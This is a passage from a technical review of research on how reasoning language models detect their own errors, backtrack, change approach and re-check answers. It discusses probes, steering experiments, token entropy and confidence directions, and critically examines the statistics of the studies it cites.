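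Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe's signal to correct errors. The figures below are for the 3-billion-parameter model:

- They subtracted the error direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. Accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, and the strongest setting lowered it to 47%.
- They generated 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
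- They prompted the model to revise its answers and let the probe choose between the first and second attempts, which left accuracy at 60%. Revising only the wrong answers, identified with oracle labels, raised it to 61%.
- They copied hidden states from a right solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new states reduced it to zero.

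They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, though the experiments support only a narrower claim. In the third, even perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong led to the correction of only about one in 40 of them, so the obstacle was correcting the errors. The fourth overwrote an entire hidden state, which disrupts far more than an error signal. Subtracting just the error direction in that experiment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the percentages suggest a test of about 15 problems, which would make the gain only two problems. None of the four attempts tested whether the signal affects when the model expresses doubt about its answers.

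Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, found a similar gap between detecting errors and recovering from them. They had Qwen3 models pause, ask a question about their partial solution, receive an answer from a copy of the same model and rewrite the step. A probe chose when to intervene, with help from an external scoring model. Although the model got most questions right overall, just over half of the selected attempts were at questions it had been getting wrong. On average across the paper's results, the intervention raised accuracy on those questions by 7.4 points and lowered it by 7.4 points on the selected questions that the model had been getting right. Re-answering questions without knowing which answers were wrong would also produce gains and losses that cancel out.

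Models use some internal information about uncertainty. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* cites causal evidence that models' internal confidence drives their decisions to decline to answer, and evidence that their stated confidence doesn't guide those decisions. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that inserting expressions of uncertainty into the traces of four conventional models steered them away from wrong paths. It attributes failed self-correction mainly to poor monitoring, not to a lack of response to doubt. The models also had difficulty repairing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error's location was known.

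### From a probe to a revision

A probe might identify wrong steps from a model's hidden states with an AUROC of 0.95, even if the model writes "wait" every 300 tokens regardless of whether it has made an error. The model's revisions would then not track its errors at all. A model might also revise in the right places using a signal that the probe missed, perhaps because the researchers read the wrong layer or token.

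Testing whether the signal contributes to revision requires a different experiment. In the pencil problem, researchers could sample many attempts and compare the hidden states after the wrong product, 58, with those after the right one, 68. They could then check whether the size of the difference predicts which attempts later revise that step. They could also alter the hidden state after 58 to resemble the one after 68, leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the revision disappears. If it did, and a similar-sized change in an unrelated direction did not have this effect, the internal response to the error would be helping to cause the revision.

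## Uncertainty as the trigger for backtracking

When Jiang and colleagues lowered Qwen3-8B's internal estimate of its progress, more of its traces contained phrases such as "wait", although the researchers hadn't added any mistakes. A reasoning model may therefore backtrack because it is unsure, whether or not it has found anything wrong. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, or how confident it is in an answer.

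### Token entropy

Before it writes a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum covers all possible next tokens, and the result is in bits. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.07 = 0.22 bits. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.50 = 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options.

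High entropy can have several causes, and only some of them involve a possible mistake. In the pencil problem, the model might be choosing between "so", "then" and "now" at the start of a line, which makes no difference to the answer. It might be choosing between valid methods, such as splitting 24 into 20 and 4 or splitting 17 into 10 and 7. Or it might have just written "17 × 4 =" and be spreading its probability across 68, 58 and 78. The entropy could be 1.56 bits in all three cases, but it reflects uncertainty about what is true only in the last one.

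Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct step either. A model that gives the incorrect value 58 a probability of 0.97 has an entropy of about 0.22 bits.

### What the uncertainty hypothesis predicts

The uncertainty hypothesis holds that models backtrack because they are uncertain, not because they have found an error. If so, they should leave confident errors unchecked, so a model that was sure of 58 would carry on to 248. They should also recheck correct steps they are uncertain about, so a model that wrote 68 with a probability of only 0.40 would often stop and multiply again.

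These predictions are hard to test because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. A fair test would compare right and wrong steps about which the model was equally uncertain. If only uncertainty matters, the model should backtrack equally often after both. Kou and colleagues' planted errors did make "wait" more likely, but a planted error is often something the model itself would have been unlikely to write. The model may therefore have been responding to improbable text rather than to bad arithmetic.

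In a weaker version of the hypothesis, uncertainty is the link between detecting an error and backtracking. For example, the model detects that 17 × 4 isn't 58, its confidence falls, and the lower confidence makes it more likely to write "wait". An experiment that changes confidence directly would have the same result under both versions, so it could establish that uncertainty causes backtracking, but not what normally causes the uncertainty.

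### Signals that come before "wait"

Part of the mechanism seems to predate reasoning training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, along with its base model. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 traces. The researchers ran the same traces through the base model and looked at the tokens 8 to 13 positions before those places, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. They averaged the base model's hidden states over these tokens and subtracted its overall average.

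Ward and colleagues then added the resulting direction to the reasoning model's hidden states as it wrote, a technique called steering. The model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The same direction had no such effect on the base model, so they conclude that reasoning training repurposes an existing representation.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly make the word "wait" more likely, which suggests that it represents something more abstract, possibly uncertainty, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The direction is also active through much of a trace, often without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. Adding random noise to the hidden states also raised the frequency of "wait", though by less. Noise contains no information about mistakes, so this result fits the uncertainty hypothesis, but the noise may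 also have caused the model to write worse steps and then react to them.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same model's hidden states at the token just before "wait". They split these states into 32,768 components, called features, and estimated how much each changes the probability of "wait". They studied the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

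The features that made "wait" more likely mostly appeared around backtracking. The features that made it less likely were more varied and included some for going back to an earlier step, expressing uncertainty and wrapping up. A feature for expressing uncertainty makes "wait" less likely perhaps because the model can express doubt in other words. When the researchers strengthened one feature in a sample problem, the model wrote "I don't know" over and over.

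Troitskii and colleagues also steered four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500. All four made the solutions longer, by a median of 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed close to its original 81% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth. So the extra reasoning didn't, on balance, lead the model to correct more of its mistakes.

### Raising and lowering confidence

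A more direct test is to change a model's confidence in its answer and see whether it backtracks. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this with three open-weight 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They located every "answer proposal", a sentence in which a model arrived at a candidate answer and could plausibly have stopped. After each one, they inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the model's probabilities for the digits. They then took the difference between the average hidden states behind high and low ratings as a confidence direction.

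For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between hidden states at final proposals and at proposals after which the model kept reasoning. They then steered each model at the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". The table shows the average change in that probability, in percentage points. The last two columns give the difference between the effects of steering in opposite directions.

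| Model | Lower confidence | Higher confidence | Range, confidence direction | Range, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36.1 | −22.4 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +42.3 | −22.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's output | +40.3 | −34.1 | 74.4 | 81.4 |

The confidence direction worked about as well as the commitment direction, even though the researchers hadn't used any examples of backtracking to build it. Steering with the commitment direction had much less effect on the models' stated confidence, moving it over a range of only 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. The confidence direction is therefore more than a "stop now" signal.

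Models tend to become more confident as a trace goes on, so the direction might have encoded position. To check this, Cheng and colleagues built another version from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. It kept about 89% of the original direction's effect on backtracking.

Changing only the wording of an answer can also make a model backtrack. The researchers replaced the sentence containing the model's final proposal with a hedged version, such as "Perhaps the answer is X". The probability of a backtracking word rose by about 30 percentage points in each model. In Qwen 3, a neutral replacement raised it by 9.5 points, so the disruption of replacing a sentence explains only part of the effect. The hedge contained no evidence of a particular fault, so this is one of the clearer results supporting the uncertainty hypothesis.

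These experiments show that confidence can influence backtracking but, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, not how much it does so in ordinary traces. Without steering, stated confidence was weakly related to whether the model stopped at a proposal. The rank correlation was 0.15, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59. It was 0.21 in traces that ended in a right answer and 0.01 in traces that ended in a wrong one.

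Comparing proposals within the same trace gave somewhat higher figures, 0.26 and 0.13. A model on its way to a wrong answer still tends to become slightly more confident before it stops, but its confidence rating poorly predicts when it will stop. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, after writing that they have spent a lot of time and will go with the answer they have.

The internal direction predicted stopping better than the stated ratings did in two of the models. In traces with wrong answers, its correlation with stopping was 0.36 for Olmo and 0.58 for Qwen 3. In the model trained on R1's output, it did not correlate with stopping across all traces, but it did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word.

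### Doubt about settled answers

In the same study, about 87% of traces contained only one unique answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average across all traces. Traces with only one unique answer averaged about six proposals, so the models often returned to the same conclusion even in those traces.

The uncertainty hypothesis can explain this if models start out unsure of their answers and grow more confident with each check. The steering results fit that account. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence after a mid-trace proposal and kept it raised, the models made about four fewer proposals on average and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens, with little change in accuracy. Lowering confidence added almost five proposals and 2,511 tokens. Evidently, most of the checks that higher confidence removed weren't needed to reach the right answer.

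Raising confidence from the start of a trace was riskier. It lowered Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 problems from 80.8% to 75.8%, while steering only after 5,000 tokens lowered it to 79.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early overconfidence stops a model from reconsidering pivotal steps. That is plausible, but the percentages fit a test of 120 attempts, so the drop to 75.8% would be only six fewer correct answers. In the model trained on R1's output, accuracy was slightly lower when steering began after 5,000 tokens (58.3%) than when it began at the start (60.8%).

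*Oops, Wait* cut reasoning traces off at successive points, asked the model for an answer, and measured the probability of the correct one. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output, this probability often jumped suddenly instead of rising steadily, and many "waits" appeared near the jump. Uncertainty is a natural explanation for the "waits" before the jump, when the model hadn't yet settled on the right answer. It explains the later ones less well, because the model already strongly favoured the right answer but still wrote "wait" and checked it again. The model may have been uncertain in some way that the answer's probability didn't capture, or it may have been repeating a pattern from its training traces.

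The model also assigned "Wait" a higher average probability at the start of a paragraph in traces that ended in a wrong answer (25.8%) than in those that ended in a right one (15.4%). Harder problems could produce this difference even if the model never detected an error.

Some evidence suggests that the doubts are useful. When the researchers prevented this model from writing words typical of its wrong traces, including "wait" and "alternatively", its accuracy across three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Blocking words typical of right traces, such as "therefore", reduced it by only 0.8 points. But the experiment blocked several words together throughout the trace, so it doesn't show which doubts helped or whether they followed mistakes.

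### What entropy and word counts miss

Entropy has not reliably predicted backtracking so far, though one might expect it to if uncertainty is the trigger. Cheng and colleagues compared the entropy of mid-trace and final answer proposals, sentence by sentence, and found no significant relationship. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that higher entropy didn't consistently predict more changes of approach.

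These results may reflect a weakness in the measure more than in the hypothesis, because an average over many tokens can hide uncertainty at the point of error. Suppose a sentence has 25 tokens, of which 24 have an entropy of 0.22 bits and one, the result of a multiplication the model is unsure about, has 1.56 bits. The average is 0.27 bits, only 0.05 more than it would be without the uncertain token, and two or three free choices of wording could easily change it by more than that. Measuring entropy at an answer proposal can also miss the uncertainty, because the proposal often repeats a number that the model worked out earlier. The model might be almost certain when copying a number that it was very uncertain about when calculating it.

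Word counts are also an imperfect measure of backtracking. Ward and colleagues counted only "wait" and "hmm". Cheng and colleagues used a longer list that includes "but" and "however". The models they studied continued reasoning after every mid-trace proposal, but a word from the list came immediately after only 52% to 62% of these proposals, depending on the model.

Some models reason in their hidden states rather than in text, so their revisions don't depend on wording. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option such a model favoured at each step of a multiple-choice question. It counted a backtrack when the model favoured one option for at least three steps in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and finished on the second. The model backtracked in 32% of cases.

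In 72% of these backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of backtracks ended on the right answer. The paper describes this as directed error correction, in which the model rejects a superficial match. Because at least 72% of the backtracks abandoned a wrong answer, this is evidence against the idea that models change course merely because they are unsure.

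The paper compares the 72% with the 25% expected if the model abandoned options at random. A better baseline would be how often the model initially favoured the superficial match. If that was its first choice in most cases, most changes would abandon it whatever caused them.

### When following uncertainty means following errors

A model that responds only to uncertainty can still revise its errors more often than its correct steps. In a simplified case where each step is either uncertain or confident, two things determine how much more often:

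difference in backtracking = (share of wrong steps that are uncertain − share of right steps that are uncertain) × (backtracking rate when uncertain − backtracking rate when confident)

Suppose that a model is uncertain about 60% of its wrong steps and 10% of its right ones, and that it backtracks after 70% of uncertain steps and 10% of confident ones. It then backtracks after 46% of wrong steps and 16% of right ones, a difference of 30 points. Its backtracking is substantially sensitive to errors even though it never checks for them. However, it would fail to backtrack after 90% of its confident errors.

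Both parts of the formula matter, and a model can do well on one and less well on the other, as a study of a different decision, whether to answer a question, shows. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four conventional models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. For GPT-4o, a confidence score based on its answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round predicted which questions it declined far better than their general difficulty did.

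The team then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the low extreme and 7.0% at the high extreme. This is causal evidence, but the researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The direction may therefore have encoded the model's inclination to decline as well as its confidence in the answer.

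GPT-4o gained little from its good error signal, getting 69.1% right on the questions it chose to answer and 63.7% when it had to answer them all. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest confidence, it would have got about 94% right, assuming that the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory. The instructions for declining may explain part of the shortfall by having changed some of its answers. Still, its decisions to decline seem to have followed its confidence only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence helped to predict when they would decline, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's behaviour can thus depend on a less accurate kind of confidence even when a more accurate one is available.

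Skill at the task also limits the signal. In the tests by Servajean and Servajean, the three models' confidence ratings achieved more than half, but never all, of the sensitivity their skill allowed on each task. A real check can raise that limit by supplying new information, such as the result of a second multiplication. But under the uncertainty hypothesis, a model must be unsure before it runs the check, so it is least likely to get that information when it is confidently wrong.

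Uncertainty does not help identify mistakes that a model makes every time. If the model has learned a false fact or always misreads a certain phrase, it will assign a high probability to the wrong answer and is unlikely to backtrack. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer on every attempt to 120 of them, which made up 60% of its errors. A model that backtracked only when it was uncertain would not revise any of those answers.

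The opposite failure occurs when correct work looks unfamiliar. Jiang and colleagues' "value" fell more consistently for single-letter variable names than for bugs, so a model that relied on it might re-check a working program with strange names and leave a broken one with familiar names unchanged.

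## Corrections and changes of approach before an answer is reached

If uncertainty triggers much of a model's backtracking, the model will sometimes backtrack from correct steps. Comparing answers can't show how often this happens, because much of the backtracking occurs before the model reaches any answer. Measuring it requires judging the steps themselves.

### Doubts about individual steps

Lee and colleagues did this with 1,260 traces from five models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B. The traces cover the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 198 GPQA questions and 24 debate topics. The researchers labelled 31 other traces by hand and agreed closely on the links between steps. Google's Gemini models then labelled the full set, linking each step to the earlier steps it used, endorsed, doubted, rejected or corrected. A Gemini model also judged whether each step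 in the mathematics and science traces was correct, seeing only the steps within two links of it.

The reasoning models checked intermediate steps about three times as often as final answers. Their comments on earlier steps were also informative about correctness.

| Model's comment on a step | Steps judged correct |
|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 78.1% |
| Expressed doubt | 66.2% |
| Rejected it | 45.6% |

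Steps that the models rejected were about two and a half times as likely to be wrong as steps they endorsed (54.4% compared with 21.9%). The models were therefore sensitive to errors, but nearly half of the steps they rejected were right. The percentages cover only steps that the models commented on, so they don't show how many wrong steps passed without comment.

Some rejections of correct steps are reasonable. Under Lee and colleagues' instructions, a step counts as rejected if the model decides that a true fact doesn't apply. In one of their examples, a model recalls that van der Waals forces are weak and then dismisses them as negligible for the problem. The fact is correct, but the model may also be right to ignore it.

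The researchers also separated new mistakes from steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. In the pencil problem, 398 − 150 = 248 is a correct subtraction from a wrong total, so a model that rejects 248 is reacting to a consequence of the error. This seems common. In DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, 17.1% of rejected steps contained a new mistake and 33.8% followed from an earlier one. Only 2.4% of endorsed steps contained a new mistake.

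The figures depend on which model labels the steps. When GPT-5.1 labelled the same R1 traces, the share of rejected steps that were right rose from 49.1% to 63.2%, although endorsed steps were still right most often and rejected ones least often. The judge of correctness also makes mistakes. The researchers reviewed 153 steps it had marked as wrong and found that 61.4% were clearly wrong, 19.0% somewhat wrong and 19.6% not wrong. This review didn't cover steps marked as right, so some of the "right" steps that models rejected may contain errors the judge missed.

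### What happens to a corrected step

Sometimes a model rejects a step and writes a replacement. In these cases, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often, 20% of the time compared with 5% for the originals.

The 64% is surprisingly high, because it means most of the steps the models corrected had already been judged right. If the two percentages describe the same pairs of steps, both steps were judged right in at least 48% of the pairs (64 + 84 − 100). Two steps that contradict each other can't both be right, so the judge may have missed errors in the originals, or some of the "corrections" may only have refined or reworded a step.

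The percentages also don't show how many steps the models fixed or spoiled. Out of 100 pairs, 36 original steps and 16 replacements were wrong. The models could have fixed 20 of the 36 wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones, or fixed all 36 and spoiled 16 of the 64 right ones. If the steps that a model corrects are worse than average, resampling alone would also tend to produce better ones.

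In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of wrong steps did not contribute to the final answer, 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% contributed to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues examined by hand 30 of the errors that did not contribute. The model had switched strategy in 12 cases and explicitly corrected the error in 10.

This suggests that models often escape their mistakes, though not necessarily by noticing them. A model can drop an approach for being slow and so leave behind an error it never detected. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, left 90.0% of its errors on AIME unused, about the same as R1's 89.3%.

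A link between a correction and an error describes how the text reads, but doesn't prove that the error caused the correction. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure of influence based on how much a model's predictions for a later step change when it can't access an earlier one. In QwQ-32B and an ordinary Qwen model, this measure predicted the links no better than a rule that picked the nearest steps.

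### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted larger revisions, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Most of their traces came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they trained with reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them. They sampled eight responses to each question at 20 points in training and at four temperatures, settings that control how random the model's word choices are.

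If a trace contained a cue such as "wait", GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning model had materially revised its earlier idea, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or changing method. Uncertain cases counted as no revision. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with the majority vote of human annotators, but the comparison covered only 20 examples, and the annotators often disagreed with each other.

Several features of the experiment probably lowered the share of traces with a shift, which was 6.31% overall. GPT-4o's instructions included the statement that "these events are rare", and it received at most 4,096 characters of each trace. The mathematics prompt also limited responses to 750 tokens, which left little room to try a second method. But the models were prompted to reconsider if a check failed, so the shifts weren't entirely spontaneous.

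The paper gives conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics. The rates are 0.00% to 0.25%, depending on temperature, in the main text, but 4.70% to 5.17% in a detailed table. The higher figures are more credible because the table lists the underlying counts, such as 188 shifts in 4,000 traces, and these reproduce the 4.96% average elsewhere in the paper.

Even the higher rate may not reflect how R1 usually reasons. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 54.3% in traces without a shift, while Kou and colleagues measured 91.4% for a much smaller reasoning model on the same problems. R1 may have been running out of tokens, or the scoring program may have failed to recognise some of its answers.

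### Where the accuracy gap comes from

Traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time across the small model's three tasks, compared with 16.44% for those without. Most of this gap comes from combining very different tasks, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are generally harmful.

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
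| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.00% | 0.02% |

Rush Hour produced about 83% of the shifts and almost no correct answers. If, within each task, traces with a shift had been exactly as accurate as traces without one, the pooled accuracy of traces with a shift would still have been only about 5.2%, because so many of them came from Rush Hour. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 points.

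The mathematics results are better evidence. Traces with a shift were 18.4 points less accurate, partly because shifts are more common on harder problems. Among attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. It was also 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In crosswords, traces with a shift were 3.3 points more accurate than other attempts at the same problem, but that difference could easily be chance.

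### Why lower accuracy doesn't show that shifting harms

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for how well each attempt is going. A model may change approach because it has reached a contradiction or a dead end. Those attempts were already likely to fail, and this selection effect would make them less accurate than the others even if changing approach helped.

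In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. The first approach goes smoothly in 90 of them, and 60 of those end with the right answer. In the other 10, the model makes an early mistake, notices trouble and changes approach, which rescues 3 of them. The attempts in which the model changed approach are 30% accurate, and the rest are 67% accurate. Yet without those changes, all 10 would have failed, and the model would have got 60 right answers instead of 63.

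The 8.3-point difference therefore doesn't show whether shifts help, hurt or have no effect. They could well hurt under a tight token limit, because a model that abandons a sound method may not have enough tokens left to finish another. To measure the effect, researchers would have to take traces that are about to shift, let some shift and make the others continue with their current method.

The closest evidence of this kind comes from *Oops, Wait*, where blocking words such as "wait" lowered accuracy. But that experiment used a larger model and blocked words rather than changes of approach, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for the small models.

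### Shifts and entropy

If models shift approach in response to uncertainty, shifts should be more common in traces with higher average token entropy. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found this in crosswords, where an increase of one standard deviation in entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift. The same increase raised the odds by 19% in Rush Hour but lowered them by 42% in mathematics. The researchers suggest that high-entropy mathematics traces often wander without settling on a distinct new approach.

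They also tested whether shifts are more useful when the model is uncertain. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, compared with 22.9 points in the remaining traces. High-entropy traces were less accurate to begin with and so had less accuracy to lose, which means the smaller gap doesn't necessarily show that shifts did less damage. Among attempts at the same problem, the effect of a shift in the high-entropy group was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

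The paper's accuracy figures also conflict, and it doesn't explain why. In the entropy analysis of all 83,200 crossword traces, those with a shift were 6.2 points less accurate than those without one, but in the earlier comparison they were 10.5 points more accurate.

### The prompted second pass

The same paper reports that asking the models to reconsider improves accuracy. After each first response, the researchers queried the model again with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For the small model on mathematics, this changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts and accuracies.

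| Model | Pairs of answers | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Repair rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 320,000 | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14,176 | 55.1% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 222,658 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% |

The small model made 23,500 spoils. Blind re-answering would have produced about the same number of repairs, a repair rate of 10.8%. The model made more than twice that many repairs, so its second pass did more than repeat the first.

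But the gain doesn't show that the model could tell which answers were wrong. The small model changed 22.8% of its right answers and at least 23.3% of its wrong ones. If those were all the changes, *d*′ would be about 0.02, or almost no sensitivity to errors. The true *d*′ may be higher, because the paper doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Even a higher *d*′ wouldn't show that the model could recognize its errors, since blind re-answering can also produce one.

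The paper also doesn't make clear whether the model could see its first answer. It describes "appending" the cue, which could mean adding it to the first response, but it also says that the researchers queried the model again and varied only the added text, which could mean asking the original question afresh. If the model couldn't see its first answer, the second pass wasn't a revision, and the gain came from a better prompt. If it could, it may have found mistakes, built on useful working or finished a response that had run out of tokens.

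A useful control would be a fresh attempt with the cue but without the first response. The researchers could also estimate the resampling baseline from existing data by comparing each problem's eight first-pass responses with one another.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro write that triggering reconsideration under high entropy "reliably improves accuracy", but Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.2 points overall on mathematics. It spoiled 36,439 answers and repaired 27,106, so it did worse than blind re-answering would have done.

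The role of entropy is uncertain too. In a larger set of the small model's mathematics responses, the second pass raised accuracy by 15.4 points when the first response had high entropy and by 5.8 points otherwise. High-entropy first responses were right 19.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the rest. A new attempt at the same problem will tend to be better than an unusually bad first response, even if the model detects no error.

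When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy no longer predicted success on the second pass. It did in a smaller test with three other cues, where each standard deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2 to 2.5. The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ.

### Isolated backtracks and bursts

Checking only whether a trace contains a revision ignores when the revision happens and how many others surround it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined both in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, with 100 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking mode off, then scored its confidence that each line was a backtrack. The researchers treat this score as a measure of severity, although a minor correction can also receive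 a high confidence score.

Nearly all the traces contained backtracks. Even when the researchers counted only lines with fairly high scores (at least 50 or 60), they found backtracks in 77% to 80% of the correct traces for AIME 2024 and in 98% to 99% of the wrong ones. The median first backtrack came about 2,500 words into correct traces and 3,500 words into wrong ones. An early backtrack is therefore not a sign of failure. But correct traces also tend to be shorter, so the timing isn't strong evidence that early repair helps.

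The difference in clustering was larger. The researchers grouped backtracks into a burst if each began within 500 words of the previous one. Using the same scores, correct traces averaged about 1.2 bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces about 3.9. Because longer traces have room for more bursts, the researchers also divided each trace into 20 equal parts. In the final part, 1.6% to 1.7% of the lines in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 9.5% to 9.9% in wrong traces. They report similar differences for AIME 2025 and the same general pattern in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

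Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi interpret late bursts as a sign of unstable reasoning and early, isolated backtracks as a sign of healthy repair. That is plausible, but these averages combine attempts at easy and hard problems, so difficulty could explain much of the difference. Comparing attempts at the same problem would not remove the selection effect, because a model that is still stuck near the end has more reason to keep revising. The bursts may also include re-checks of an answer the model has already reached.

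### Why the studies seem to disagree

On these counts, reasoning models check intermediate steps 19 times per trace, most of Qwen3-8B's traces contain a clear backtrack, and only about one trace in 16 contains a change of approach. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. The trace for the pencil problem contains a corrected step and probably several backtracks, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro would count no change of approach in it, because they told their human annotators to ignore small arithmetic fixes. The small models in their study also wrote at most 750 tokens on mathematics, while the Qwen3-8B traces averaged about 9,000 words.

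The studies also measure success differently. Lee and colleagues judge whether the new step is better than the old one, while the other two studies measure whether the final answer is right. A model can repair three steps correctly and still fail because of a fourth. It can also make more repairs in its failed attempts because those attempts contain more mistakes. So corrections can improve the steps they replace even though the traces with the most corrections are the least likely to end in a right answer.

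## Re-checking an answer that has already been reached

Reasoning models often keep working after reaching an answer to the whole question. Several studies have measured how often this later work corrects a mistake.

### What eight models did after their first answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests. They gave gpt-oss-120b each problem with a line-numbered trace and asked it to list every line that stated an answer, or a value one trivial step away from an answer, without judging correctness. A program then graded the answers. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

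The researchers counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. They report that it used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, although the token averages in the paper's appendix give about 15% to 41%. Reflection raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The answer rarely changed from one candidate to the next, and in most cases under 2% of pairs of consecutive candidates went from wrong to right.

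The amount of re-checking also depended little on how hard the problem was. Magistral Small, a model from Mistral, took 12,539 tokens on average to reach its first answer on AIME 2024 and wrote another 6,424 afterwards. On the much easier MATH-500 problems, it took 3,547 tokens to reach its first answer and wrote another 5,936 afterwards.

### Why a high confirmation rate isn't a failure

A good check confirms an answer that is right. Suppose a model checks 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and confirms all of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. It confirms 94% of the answers overall, while a perfect checker would confirm 80%. The share of wrong answers it confirms, 14 out of 20 or 70%, is more informative than the overall rate.

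Counting pairs of candidates also makes repairs look rarer than they are. If a trace contains a wrong answer followed by four right ones, only one of its four pairs is a repair, even though the model fixed its only mistake.

Kang and colleagues report each kind of change as a share of all pairs, not of the pairs that start with a wrong answer. But they do report first and final accuracy, which give a rough estimate:

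net repairs per wrong first answer = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

The accuracies below are averages over the five tests, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | First answer | Final answer | Net repairs per wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
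| Qwen3-8B trained on R1-0528's output | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's output | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's output | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

On balance, more than four-fifths of the wrong first answers remained wrong. This figure is net of right answers that became wrong, so it doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. Qwen3-8B could have corrected 19% of its wrong answers without spoiling any right ones, or corrected 40% and spoiled about 5% of its right ones. The models did somewhat better than blind re-answering, which would produce no net improvement on average.

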